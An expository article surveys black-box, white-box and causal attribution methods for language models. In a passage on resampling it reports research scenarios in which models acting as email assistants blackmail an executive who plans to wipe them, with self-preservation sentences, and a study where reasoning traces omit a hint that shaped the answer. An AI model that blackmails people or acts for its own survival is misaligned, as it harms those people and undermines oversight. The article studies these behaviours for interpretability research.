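# Comparing black-box, white-box and causal attribution methods for language models

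## What attribution methods try to explain

An attribution method scores the parts of a language model's input, written reasoning or internal network by how responsible each is for a given output. Researchers use these methods to debug wrong answers and look for biases. Dozens exist, and two methods often attribute the same output to different parts.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the kind of question attribution methods try to answer. A model reads "A report about the Impressionists" and continues with "has" rather than "have". Based on English grammar, we would expect the singular subject "report" to favor "has" and the plural "Impressionists" to favor "have". An attribution method is meant to determine whether the model's computation follows the grammar.

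### From text to prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the software draws the next token from them. If "has" and "have" were the only candidates, with logits of 2 and 0, softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 5 to both logits would leave those probabilities unchanged. A logit therefore means little by itself, so researchers often work with the difference between two.

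The model computes logits from the input through a series of processing steps called layers, each of which updates a list of numbers at every token position. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Most layers contain many attention heads. For a given position, an attention head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds in information from each in proportion to its weight. A gradient is the rate at which an output number, such as the logit of "has", would change if one of the numbers feeding into it changed very slightly.

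Reasoning models write a long text, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. In *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a 48-layer model's traces for hard mathematics questions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Because the software draws tokens at random, the same model can reach different answers from the same point. A rollout is one sampled continuation up to the final answer, and many rollouts from one point give a distribution of final answers.

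### Units and scores

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution narrowly as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per input feature. It distinguishes attribution from explanation, a broader category that also includes examples, rules and concepts. By this definition, a list of scores for the words in a prompt is an attribution, but it doesn't explain how the model combined those words.

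A unit is the part that receives a score, and it need not be a word. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that three research communities have been solving versions of one problem. Each seeks a function that assigns scores for a given output, but they score different things: features of the input, examples in the training data, or components of the network such as neurons, attention heads and layers. Training data is a separate subject because the natural test is to remove an example and retrain the model. Input features and components can both be studied in a model whose training is over, so a researcher can examine them side by side on the same output.

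Zhang and colleagues support the claim with a catalogue of techniques that recur from one community to the next:

- Perturbation means changing a unit and measuring what happens to the output. Early work on image classifiers covered patches of a picture with grey squares. Work on components overwrites the activation of a neuron or an attention head.
- Gradient methods estimate the effect of a change from the slope. They can score every word in a prompt, or every component in a network, in a few passes through the model instead of one pass per unit.
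- Linear approximation fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour and reads off the weights. LIME, a widely used method, does this for parts of the input, and a method called COAR does it for components.

The parallel explains why a weakness found in one field tends to turn up in another, but it has limits. Removing the word "report" and removing an attention head are both perturbations, but removing the word measures how much the output depends on a piece of text, while removing the head measures how much it depends on a part of the model. Two methods that share a technique may therefore have no reason to give matching scores. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that some useful distinctions do not carry over between the fields. Some methods for input features work on any model and others are built for one kind of model, whereas a method for components always depends on how the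 model is built.

Sentences in a reasoning trace don't fit neatly into this scheme, because each one is output when the model writes it and input to everything the model writes afterwards. A sentence can therefore be the thing to explain or part of the explanation. Bogdan and colleagues chose the sentence as their unit because it is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several reasoning steps. This choice rests as much on convenience as on how the model works, since the model computes token by token.

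Every score also needs a comparison. Saying that "report" raised the probability of "has" means that the probability would have been lower with something else in its place. The size of the effect depends on the replacement, which could be a blank, another noun or an average over many nouns. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions, and they want authors to report the reference point along with the scores. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask for something similar, using the statistical term "estimand" for the precise quantity that a method targets. The output explained, the unit, the change made and the comparison case together determine a method's estimand, or target quantity.

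### Measuring a change and comparing two rankings

Many attribution scores record how far an output moved, and the output is often a whole set of probabilities. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, reduces the difference between two such sets to one number. For each possible outcome, take the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, then average these logarithms using the first probabilities as weights:

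KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose a model gives "has" a probability of 0.9 and "have" 0.1, and deleting "report" from the input changes both to 0.5. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. If the deletion left both probabilities unchanged, the divergence would be zero.

KL divergence depends on the order in which the two sets of probabilities are compared. Swapping them in this example gives 0.51 instead of 0.37, so researchers have to state which comes first. KL divergence also doesn't show the direction of a change. A model that started at 0.1 and 0.9 and moved to an even split would also score 0.37, although the deletion would then have made "has" more likely instead of less likely. When researchers estimate probabilities by counting final answers in a limited number of rollouts, an answer that appears in the first set but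 not in the second makes the result infinite unless they smooth the counts.

Spearman correlation instead compares two lists of scores for the same units, using only the order of the scores. Suppose one method scores the last four words of the prompt by deleting each in turn, and ranks them "report", "Impressionists", "the", "about". Another method scores them by attention weight and ranks them "report", "the", "Impressionists", "about". The two orders differ by one swap in the middle, and the Spearman correlation is 0.8. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0. Because the measure uses only ranks, it can compare drops in probability with attention weights, which have no common scale. However, it treats a unit that ranks first by a wide margin the same as one that ranks first by a narrow margin.

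### Access and intervention

Bogdan and colleagues use three labels common in the field for their methods. They call resampling sentences "black-box", reading attention weights "white-box" and blocking attention to a sentence "causal". These labels are useful, but they do not divide the methods by a single criterion.

"Black-box" and "white-box" describe access to a model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them to a system and analyse its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access falls between the two and gives limited internal information, in which they include the probabilities of output tokens. For attribution, it is more convenient to treat these probabilities as black-box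 output, because a provider can return them without exposing activations. A black-box method then uses only the input text and the output text or probabilities. *TokenSHAP* (2024), which introduces a way to score prompt tokens, also sorts explanation methods by whether they need the model's internal structure.

In a causal method, the researcher changes something and measures the effect. Joshi and colleagues take their test for causal claims from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who separated questions about association (do A and B go together?) from questions about intervention (does changing A change B?). Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher can say that the layer contains information about refusal, but not that it produces refusal, because something in an earlier layer could be driving both. If overwriting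 the activations changes the refusal rate, the researcher can make the stronger claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. Even this doesn't show that the layer is the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

Access and intervention are independent of each other, so they form a grid with four cells.

| | Text and probabilities only | Internal quantities |
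|---|---|---|
| **Observes** | Compare logged prompts that happen to contain a phrase with prompts that do not | Read the attention weight on "report" |
| **Intervenes** | Delete "report" from the prompt and compare the probability of "has" | Replace one attention head's activation with its value from another prompt |

The three labels obscure the lower left cell, which contains interventions that need no access to the model's internals. Deleting a sentence from a prompt is a full intervention because the experimenter makes the change, holds the rest of the prompt fixed and measures the result. Joshi and colleagues list both perturbing prompts and overwriting activations as interventions. In the simplest version, which Ferrando and colleagues describe, the experimenter takes the probability of a token with the full prompt and subtracts its probability with one input token removed. They also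 connect this method to interventions inside the network. Resampling a sentence of a reasoning trace belongs in the same cell, and Bogdan and colleagues describe the resulting scores as measures of causal influence. The field usually uses "causal" for the methods in the lower right cell, but "causal attribution inside the model" is a more exact name for them.

The upper left cell contains little that is useful for attribution. Logged prompts that contain a given phrase tend to differ from the others in many other ways, any of which might explain a difference in output. A researcher with black-box access can nearly always edit the prompt and run it again, so there is seldom a reason to rely on the logs alone.

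Gradients are harder to classify as observation or intervention. Computing one changes nothing in the model, and Sarpong and Commey class all gradient-based methods as associational. But a gradient also estimates the effect of a very small change, and attribution patching, a method for scoring components, uses gradients to estimate the results of interventions without carrying them out. It seems best to classify gradients as observational and to check in each case how well they predict the effects of larger changes. Joshi and colleagues go further and classify all feature attribution as observational. That is right for gradients and attention weights, but not for methods that delete words, because their own list of interventions includes those methods.

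### Who can use which methods

Anyone with enough computing power can apply every method in the grid to a model with published weights. The model that Bogdan and colleagues studied most closely, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, has published weights, so they could resample its sentences, read its attention weights and block its attention on the same traces. Applying their results to a larger model with unpublished weights means reasoning by analogy.

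Developers could also let outsiders work on a model's internals without giving them the weights. Under what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, a researcher runs arbitrary procedures on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters. In principle, this would make the right-hand column of the grid available to people outside the company.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, likewise find that evaluators can often only query a model and examine its outputs, sometimes with the reasoning trace. Evaluators may not even get the output probabilities. Developers have a motive to withhold these because, as Charnock and colleagues note, an evaluator can use them to work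 out details of a model's size and architecture. Without probabilities, a researcher can still run each version of a prompt many times and count the answers, but this costs more and gives noisier results.

Reasoning traces are often unavailable as well. Developer documentation from OpenAI, which covers models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, says that the company's programming interface reports how many reasoning tokens a model used but does not return their text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks those who host its open-weight models through one common interface to return the raw reasoning by default, but says that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this feature there for the time being. An outsider studying one of those hosted models therefore cannot score its attention heads or the sentences of its reasoning, but can still edit the prompt and compare the answers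 before and after.

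## Black-box attribution by changing the text

The most direct way to find out whether a piece of text mattered is to remove it, run the model again and compare the outputs. Leave-one-out deletion does this for one unit at a time, while Shapley values and linear surrogates combine the results of many deletions. Resampling replaces a sentence with another that the model generates.

### Deleting one unit at a time

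The leave-one-out score of unit i is the drop in the log probability of the original response R:

LOO(i) = log p(R | all units) − log p(R | all units except i)

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. Computing each probability takes one forward pass, a single run of the model over a finished text that gives the probability of every token in the text without generating anything new. A prompt with d units therefore needs d + 1 passes, one for the original prompt and one for each changed version.

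A unit can get a high score without supporting the response. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sources that cause a model to make a statement from sources that support the statement. If a model misreads a sentence in a news article and makes a false claim, deleting that sentence should make the claim less likely. The sentence then gets a high score even though it doesn't support the claim.

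Cohen-Wang and colleagues score one claim inside a longer response by keeping everything the model wrote before the claim and measuring the probability of the claim alone. This can hide a source when the response has already repeated a fact from the deleted sentence, because the model can take the fact from its own earlier words and the deletion changes the claim's probability little.

Redundancy in the prompt causes the same problem. Suppose two sentences both say that a meeting is on Tuesday. The model answers "Tuesday" with probability 0.9 if the prompt contains at least one of them, and with probability 0.1 if it contains neither. Deleting either sentence alone doesn't change the probability, so both get a score of zero, even though deleting both would lower it by 0.8.

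### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply them to a prompt, start with no units, add the units back in a random order, and record how much the response's probability rises when unit i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average rise over all possible orders. If v(S) is the probability of the response when only the units in the set S remain, then

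φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S come before i.

In the Tuesday example, whichever sentence is added first raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 0.4. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full prompt and the empty one, which here is 0.8. The equal split seems a fair account of responsibility, but it is a poor guide to editing, because deleting just one of the two sentences would not change the probability.

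Exact Shapley values are rarely practical to compute. Twenty sentences have more than a million subsets, so methods such as TokenSHAP estimate the average from a sample of them. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines Shapley values with retrieval from a precomputed store of the context, so a user can trace a single number, year or name in an answer.

### Fitting a linear model to many deletions

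LIME's weighted sum is a surrogate, a simple model that a researcher studies in place of a complicated one. LIME fits the surrogate to the complicated model's outputs on many randomly changed versions of an input, and versions close to the original count for more in the fit.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapt this approach to the sentences of a context:

1. Draw random subsets of the sentences, keeping each sentence with probability one half, and delete the rest.
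2. For each shortened context, compute the probability p of the original response and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present, and use its weights as scores.

The Tuesday example shows why the probabilities are converted to log-odds. The weighted sum that best fits the raw probabilities is 0.3 plus 0.4 for each sentence present, which predicts an impossible probability of 1.1 when both are present. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so any value the weighted sum predicts corresponds to a possible probability.

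The fit in step 3 uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. When only a few sentences matter, LASSO can determine the weights from fewer shortened versions than there are sentences, which ordinary regression cannot do. This saves a great deal of computation. In one example, a context about Antarctica had 98 sentences, and 32 shortened versions were enough for a close fit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that only a few sentences mattered for summaries and answers by the model Llama-3-8B. The method would work less well for a response that drew a little on every sentence.

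The surrogate also estimates a different quantity from leave-one-out deletion. ContextCite keeps each sentence with probability one half, so a typical version of the Antarctica context lacks about 49 sentences, whereas leave-one-out deletion removes one. *AttriBoT* (2024), which presents ways to compute leave-one-out scores with less computation, describes ContextCite as an approximation to them. That description is accurate when the effects of separate deletions add up, but not in the Tuesday example, where the fit to the raw probabilities gives each sentence a score of 0.4 and leave-one-out deletion gives each zero.

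All of these calculations need the probability of a fixed response, which many providers withhold. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) reserve "black-box" for methods that use text alone. They train a surrogate on a model's observed outputs to score how well a prompt sentence and a response sentence fit together. They then use the surrogate to train a small network that produces the attributions. Once trained, the network needs no further queries to the original model, but any error in the surrogate can carry over into the attributions.

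### Scoring each step of a trace against every earlier one

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, extend the linear approach to reasoning traces with an algorithm called AttriCoT. They split the prompt into units x₁ to x_S, and the trace and final answer into units y₁ to y_T. Each unit that the model writes gets its own equation:

log p(yₜ | earlier units) = γₜ + Σ αₛₜ · I(xₛ) + Σ βᵣₜ · I(yᵣ) + uₜ

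The first sum runs over the prompt and the second over the units written before yₜ. I(·) equals 1 if a unit is present and 0 if the experimenter has deleted it. The weights α and β are the attribution scores, γₜ is a constant and uₜ is an error term. In causal inference, equations like these are called structural equations, and they predict what happens when someone sets a variable directly.

AttriCoT deletes each unit in turn, runs one forward pass on each shortened text, and records the average log probability per token of every remaining output unit. It then fits the equations by linear regression. Because one pass covers all the later units, the number of passes grows linearly with the number of units. With 5 prompt units and 100 output units, AttriCoT produces 5,450 scores from 106 passes, one for each deletion and one for the original text.

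In the default version, the regression adds nothing to leave-one-out deletion because each weight equals the leave-one-out difference. For any yₜ, the informative measurements are the original text and one deletion for each earlier unit, which matches the number of unknowns. Wei and colleagues used no penalty in their reported runs, so the fit is exact. In this version, γₜ is extrapolated from texts that each lack a single unit, although they interpret it as the log probability of yₜ with nothing before it.

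A second version also deletes randomly chosen pairs of units, and in their tests it did only slightly better. It is unlikely to solve the redundancy problem, because it samples too few pairs. With 105 units, the algorithm samples 105 of the 5,460 possible pairs, so it will usually miss any given pair of sentences with the same meaning.

### Replacing a sentence instead of deleting it

Deletion often leaves an off-distribution input, a text unlike any the model processes in normal use. If a trace adds up three numbers and then continues "So the total is 187", deleting the addition leaves a total with no calculation before it. The probability of the next sentence may fall because the model relied on the addition or because the text no longer makes sense, and the score combines both effects. Replacing the deleted sentence with a placeholder, an alternative that Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention,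 also produces an unusual text.

Resampling avoids this by cutting the trace just before a sentence and letting the model continue, so the replacement is always something the model could have written. The model also rewrites the later sentences, so a sentence can affect the answer both directly and through the steps that follow from it. AttriCoT, by contrast, keeps the later text unchanged.

Bogdan and colleagues used resampling to study DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of mathematics questions, and picked 10 hard ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they kept one trace with a correct answer and one with an incorrect answer, 20 in total, and generated 100 rollouts per condition. They left out the sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts agreed. These problems suit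 the method, because resampling can't detect a sentence's effect on an answer that never varies, but the results therefore describe problems that the model solves only some of the time.

They first tried a simpler measure from earlier work, which they call forced-answer importance. They interrupted the model before and after each sentence, added a phrase that made it state its final answer immediately, and repeated this 100 times at each point. The sentence's score is the KL divergence between the two sets of answers. This measure can undervalue sentences when a necessary step comes later. If the model can't answer until it has done a calculation near the end of the trace, forced answers will be wrong at every earlier point, and the sentence that led to the calculation will look useless.

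Resampling importance lets the model finish its reasoning instead. For sentence Sᵢ, one set of 100 rollouts starts just after the sentence, and another starts just before it, so that the model writes some replacement Tᵢ:

resampling importance = KL( answers without Sᵢ ‖ answers with Sᵢ )

Suppose 30% of rollouts without the sentence and 80% of rollouts with it reach the answer 19, and the rest reach 20. The sentence's importance is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

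The replacement may mean the same as the original, however. In one trace, the original sentence proposed working out a number's decimal value, and one of the replacements proposed converting the number to decimal first. That rollout shows little about what would have happened without the idea. Counterfactual importance therefore uses only the rollouts in which Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ:

counterfactual importance = KL( answers without Sᵢ, where Tᵢ differs from Sᵢ ‖ answers with Sᵢ )

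To compare the meaning of each replacement with the original, Bogdan and colleagues used a small model that turns a sentence into a list of 384 numbers. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and counted a replacement as different if the similarity was below 0.8. This was the median similarity for all pairs of original and replacement, so the filter discards about half of the rollouts overall. The threshold is a convenient cut-off with no deeper justification. Two sentences that differ only in a crucial number may well score above it.

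The filter can greatly change a score. Suppose that 60 of the 100 replacements repeat the original idea and lead to 19 in 80% of cases, while the other 40 lead to 19 in 30% of cases. Without the filter, 60% of all replacements lead to 19 and the importance is about 0.10. With the filter, the importance is 0.58. Plain resampling gives the lower score because the more often replacements match the original, the closer the two sets of answers become. Bogdan and colleagues warn of the opposite, that plain resampling may overestimate the importance of sentences that the model tends to repeat.

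They also use rollouts to measure how a sentence Sᵢ affects a particular later sentence. The score is the probability that the later sentence, or a close match, appears when Sᵢ is present, minus its probability when a different sentence replaces Sᵢ. In a problem about counting the digits in page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. Unlike KL divergence, this score can be negative. For example, a sentence that added up all the 4s lowered the probability of a later recheck by 0.22.

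### Noise and cost

An average trace has 144 sentences, so resampling each one 100 times takes about 14,400 rollouts, each possibly thousands of tokens long. AttriCoT needs roughly one forward pass per sentence. Even with 100 rollouts per sentence, the resampling estimates can be noisy, because some sentences have few replacements that differ in meaning. Bogdan and colleagues warn about cases with fewer than ten. In the example above, if only ten rollouts passed the filter and three of them reached 19, the score would still be 0.58. If two reached it, the score would be 0.83, and if four did, 0.38. Because KL divergence is never negative, noise also gives positive scores to sentences that have no effect.

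In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measure how much each step changes the probability of reaching the trace's final answer, which reinforcement learning researchers call the step's advantage. Testing each step separately produced many false positives, because estimates from 50 rollouts per step were noisy and a response had hundreds of steps. They therefore assume that the probability stays constant except for occasional jumps, which lets them pool rollouts from neighbouring steps. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 0.1.

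Such steps were fairly rare and hard to spot by reading. In one geometry trace, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The probability of its eventual answer did not change when the possible error was in the problem setup, but rose from about 52% to 94% when it was in the coordinates of one point. Du and colleagues also asked language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text alone. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the measurement noise.

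Advantage does not filter alternative steps by meaning. If a model writes nearly the same step every time, the probability before the step already accounts for it, so the advantage is close to zero whatever the step contains. Advantage therefore measures whether writing this step instead of a typical alternative mattered, while counterfactual importance comes closer to measuring whether the step's content mattered.

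Researchers can also spread the rollouts over many traces. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job candidate. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, sampled one rollout from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences to average their effects. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" was followed by a final "no" 99% of the time, so correlation alone would have ranked it near the top. But its effect was tiny, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

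### Sentences that come back

The meaning filter checks only the replacement sentence. If the model writes the missing idea two sentences later, the answers hardly change and the original sentence looks unimportant. Single deletions have a similar problem. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing one reasoning step at a time revealed little about which steps mattered. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover the correct answer from other steps.

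Macar and colleagues resample repeatedly because a removed idea can reappear later in the text. They resample from the sentence, search the new text for its closest match, and if the match is close enough, resample again from there. They continue until the idea no longer reappears. The sentence's resilience is the number of rounds in which the idea reappears. They then compute a stricter score, counterfactual++ importance, using only rollouts in which nothing similar to the sentence appears from that point on.

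They tried this on a scenario in which a model acts as a company's email assistant. The emails show that an executive is about to wipe the system and that he is having an affair, and the model sometimes responds with blackmail. They used 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four models. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats, while sentences that formed a plan scored higher.

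The low scores are more convincing than the high ones. Counterfactual++ importance selects rollouts by what they contain after the change, and a rollout that ends in blackmail will nearly always contain some plan for it. Selecting only the rollouts without such a plan therefore removes most of the blackmail, whatever the original sentence contributed. Self-preservation sentences are not tied to the outcome in this way.

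### Hand-written edits and resampled ones

Resampling takes much more computation than editing a trace by hand, so it matters whether the two give different results. Macar and colleagues compared them by inserting sentences that might deter a model from blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. For the hand edits, they wrote some sentences themselves and took others from another model's traces or from the same model in a different context. For the resampled versions, they let the model continue from the chosen point many times and kept the sentences that expressed the intended meaning.

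The hand-written and borrowed sentences had almost no effect on how often the model chose blackmail. Resampled sentences had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. The contrast was smaller in the text just after the insertion. The model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 24.5% of hand-written sentences and 11.4% of resampled ones, but it changed its plan after 64.7% and 67.4%, respectively.

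The results differed on mathematics problems, where the model ignored 9.2% of hand-written insertions and 32.3% of resampled ones, and changed its plan more often after the hand-written ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. The blackmail results may also partly reflect the resampled sentences often being more specific. For example, "However, that's speculative" responds to the preceding thought, while "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere. The experiments tested insertions, so they give only indirect evidence about deletions, but they do show that a weak response to an artificial edit is poor evidence that the idea in it has no influence.

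### Influence is not truthful reporting

Wei and colleagues explain that "faithfulness" can mean either that a reasoning trace represents the model's hidden computation or that its written steps contribute to the answer. Deletion and resampling test only the second property. A sentence can change the answer because the model uses it as input, even if the sentence misdescribes the computation that produced it.

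An experiment by Macar and colleagues shows that a model's written reasoning can influence its answer while leaving out a hint that shaped both. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they chose a reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied longer and longer portions of the trace into a prompt that contained no hint, and sampled 100 rollouts from each. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the trace, and the rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence.

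Similarly, a low score for the sentences that express a motive does not rule out that motive, which could act through the model's internal states without depending on any sentence in the trace. Macar and colleagues show that the final decision to blackmail depends little on the sentences about survival, but they do not claim to have settled whether self-preservation plays a part.

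## White-box attribution by reading the model's internals

White-box methods take far less compute than resampling because most need only one or two passes over a finished text. Attention weights are available as soon as the model has processed the text. Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation need one more pass, backwards from the output to the input. But each method makes assumptions about how these internal numbers relate to responsibility for the output.

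### Gradients

Before the first layer, a language model converts each token into a list of numbers, the token's embedding. Let x be an embedding and f(x) the output to explain, such as the logit of "has". If the embedding changes by a small amount δ, the gradient predicts the new output:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σₖ δₖ · ∂f/∂xₖ

A gradient lies between observing and intervening, because it predicts the effect of a tiny intervention without anyone carrying it out. The prediction may be wrong when the embedding moves a long way, as it does when one word replaces another. Attribution patching has the same weakness.

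The simplest gradient scores use only the size of the slope. Gradient times input also multiplies each slope by the number it belongs to:

score = Σₖ xₖ · ∂f/∂xₖ

Setting δ to −x in the first equation shows that this score estimates how much the output would drop if the token's embedding were set to zero, assuming the output changes linearly along the way.

This assumption fails when the output has levelled off. Take the earlier example of two sentences that both give Tuesday as the meeting day. Let a and b stand for how strongly each sentence is present, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the probability of "Tuesday" is

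0.1 + 0.8 × min(a + b, 1)

With both sentences fully present, a + b is 2, so weakening either one slightly has no effect. Both gradients are therefore zero, so gradient times input scores each sentence zero, as leave-one-out deletion does.

Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline input x′, which stands for missing information, to the real input x:

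IGₖ = (xₖ − x′ₖ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xₖ dα

In the Tuesday example, with a baseline of a = b = 0, the slope for each sentence is 0.8 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. Each sentence therefore scores the average, 0.4, which is the same as its Shapley value. The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at many points along the path. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, estimates that this takes roughly 50 to 300 passes through the model.

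Scores can satisfy completeness even when the baseline is wrong. If the baseline kept the first Tuesday sentence and left out only the second, the output would be 0.9 at both ends of the path and both sentences would score zero. For language models, Bau Lab lists zero embeddings, padding tokens, average embeddings and random text as possible baselines, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

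The path from the baseline to the input is also a problem. A point halfway between the embeddings of a padding token and "report" may not correspond to any word, so the method averages slopes at inputs unlike those the model was trained on. A variant called Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients follows a curved path that stays closer to the embeddings of real words, but its scores still depend on the baseline.

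### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the numbers in the layer below, then repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the input. Suppose that a number zⱼ in one layer is a weighted sum of numbers xᵢ in the layer below, with weights wᵢⱼ. If zⱼ has relevance Rⱼ, the basic rule gives xᵢ the relevance

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) ] · Rⱼ

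where ε is a small number with the same sign as zⱼ. For example, if two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a sum of 4, and the sum has relevance 4, they get relevance of about 6 and −2. The total stays nearly the same from layer to layer, apart from what goes to ε and to any constant terms in the sums.

The ε matters when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 6 and −5.9, the sum is 0.1, and without ε a relevance of 1 would split into 60 and −59. A larger ε reduces the magnitude of these scores but discards some of the relevance.

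LRP is based on the assumption that an input's share of a sum is its share of the responsibility. In a network made only of weighted sums and ReLU functions, which set negative numbers to zero, the basic rule with ε = 0 gives the same scores as gradient times input. If such a network computed the Tuesday formula, LRP would therefore again give both sentences zero. LRP differs from gradient methods mainly in the special rules researchers add for other operations.

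Attention layers need such rules. An attention head's output at position i is

oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · vⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight on position j and vⱼ, called a value vector, is the information the head takes from there. Both factors depend on the text. A simple adaptation of LRP treats the weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the value vectors, but then a word that only affects where the head attends gets no credit for doing so.

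AttnLRP, an adaptation from 2024, divides the relevance of each product equally between the attention weight and the value vector. It then propagates the weights' share back through the softmax that produced them. If sⱼ is the raw score that the softmax turned into weight Aⱼ, and Rⱼ is the relevance of that weight, the raw score gets

R(sⱼ) = sⱼ · ( Rⱼ − Aⱼ · Σₖ Rₖ )

AttnLRP derives its softmax rule by replacing the softmax with a linear approximation around the actual input. At normalisation layers, which rescale activations, it passes relevance back unchanged.

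The equal split is justified by Shapley values with a baseline of zero, which also give each factor half because the product is zero if either factor is zero. This dependence on a baseline is easy to overlook. The softmax rule has a similar weakness, since adding 5 to every raw score leaves the attention weights unchanged but generally changes how the rule divides relevance among the scores. LRP therefore still relies on a comparison case, but builds the choice into its rules instead of asking the user for a baseline.

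### Attention weights

An attention head computes its weights by comparing a query vector qᵢ at the current position with a key vector kⱼ at each position it can attend to:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of the vectors. The simplest attention-based attribution uses Aᵢⱼ as the score of token j.

A score based on attention weights leaves out the value vectors. If one position has a weight of 0.6 and a value vector near zero, it can contribute less to the head's output than a position with a weight of 0.1 and a large value vector. The score also doesn't account for what later layers do with the information. Since attention weights are never negative, they can't show that a word made an output less likely.

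Using attention weights as token scores further assumes that position j still represents token j. This is true at the first layer, but each layer mixes in information from other positions. A method called attention rollout tries to correct for this by multiplying the matrices of attention weights from successive layers:

Ã⁽ˡ⁾ = A⁽ˡ⁾ · Ã⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

Suppose the last position attends to "the" with a weight of 0.9 in the second layer, and "the" attends to "report" with a weight of 0.8 in the first. Rollout multiplies these weights to give "report" a score of 0.72 along this path. The full method also adjusts each attention matrix because a layer adds to a position's existing activations instead of replacing them. According to Bau Lab, rollout scores match gradient and deletion scores better than raw attention does, but rollout still treats the model as a chain of weighted averages and leaves out the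 value vectors.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Much of the debate about attention concerns an older kind of model, the recurrent network, which reads text word by word and updates a running state. In the late 2010s, researchers often put a single attention layer on top of such a network and presented heatmaps of the attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on recurrent networks that read text in both directions. They reasoned that if the weights explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

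Jain and Wallace compared rankings of words using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradient scores and about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. On posts about hockey or baseball, the averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.14. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradient scores rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. This supports their proposed explanation that a recurrent network's state at one word also contains information about other words, so the attention weight at that position applies to more than that word.

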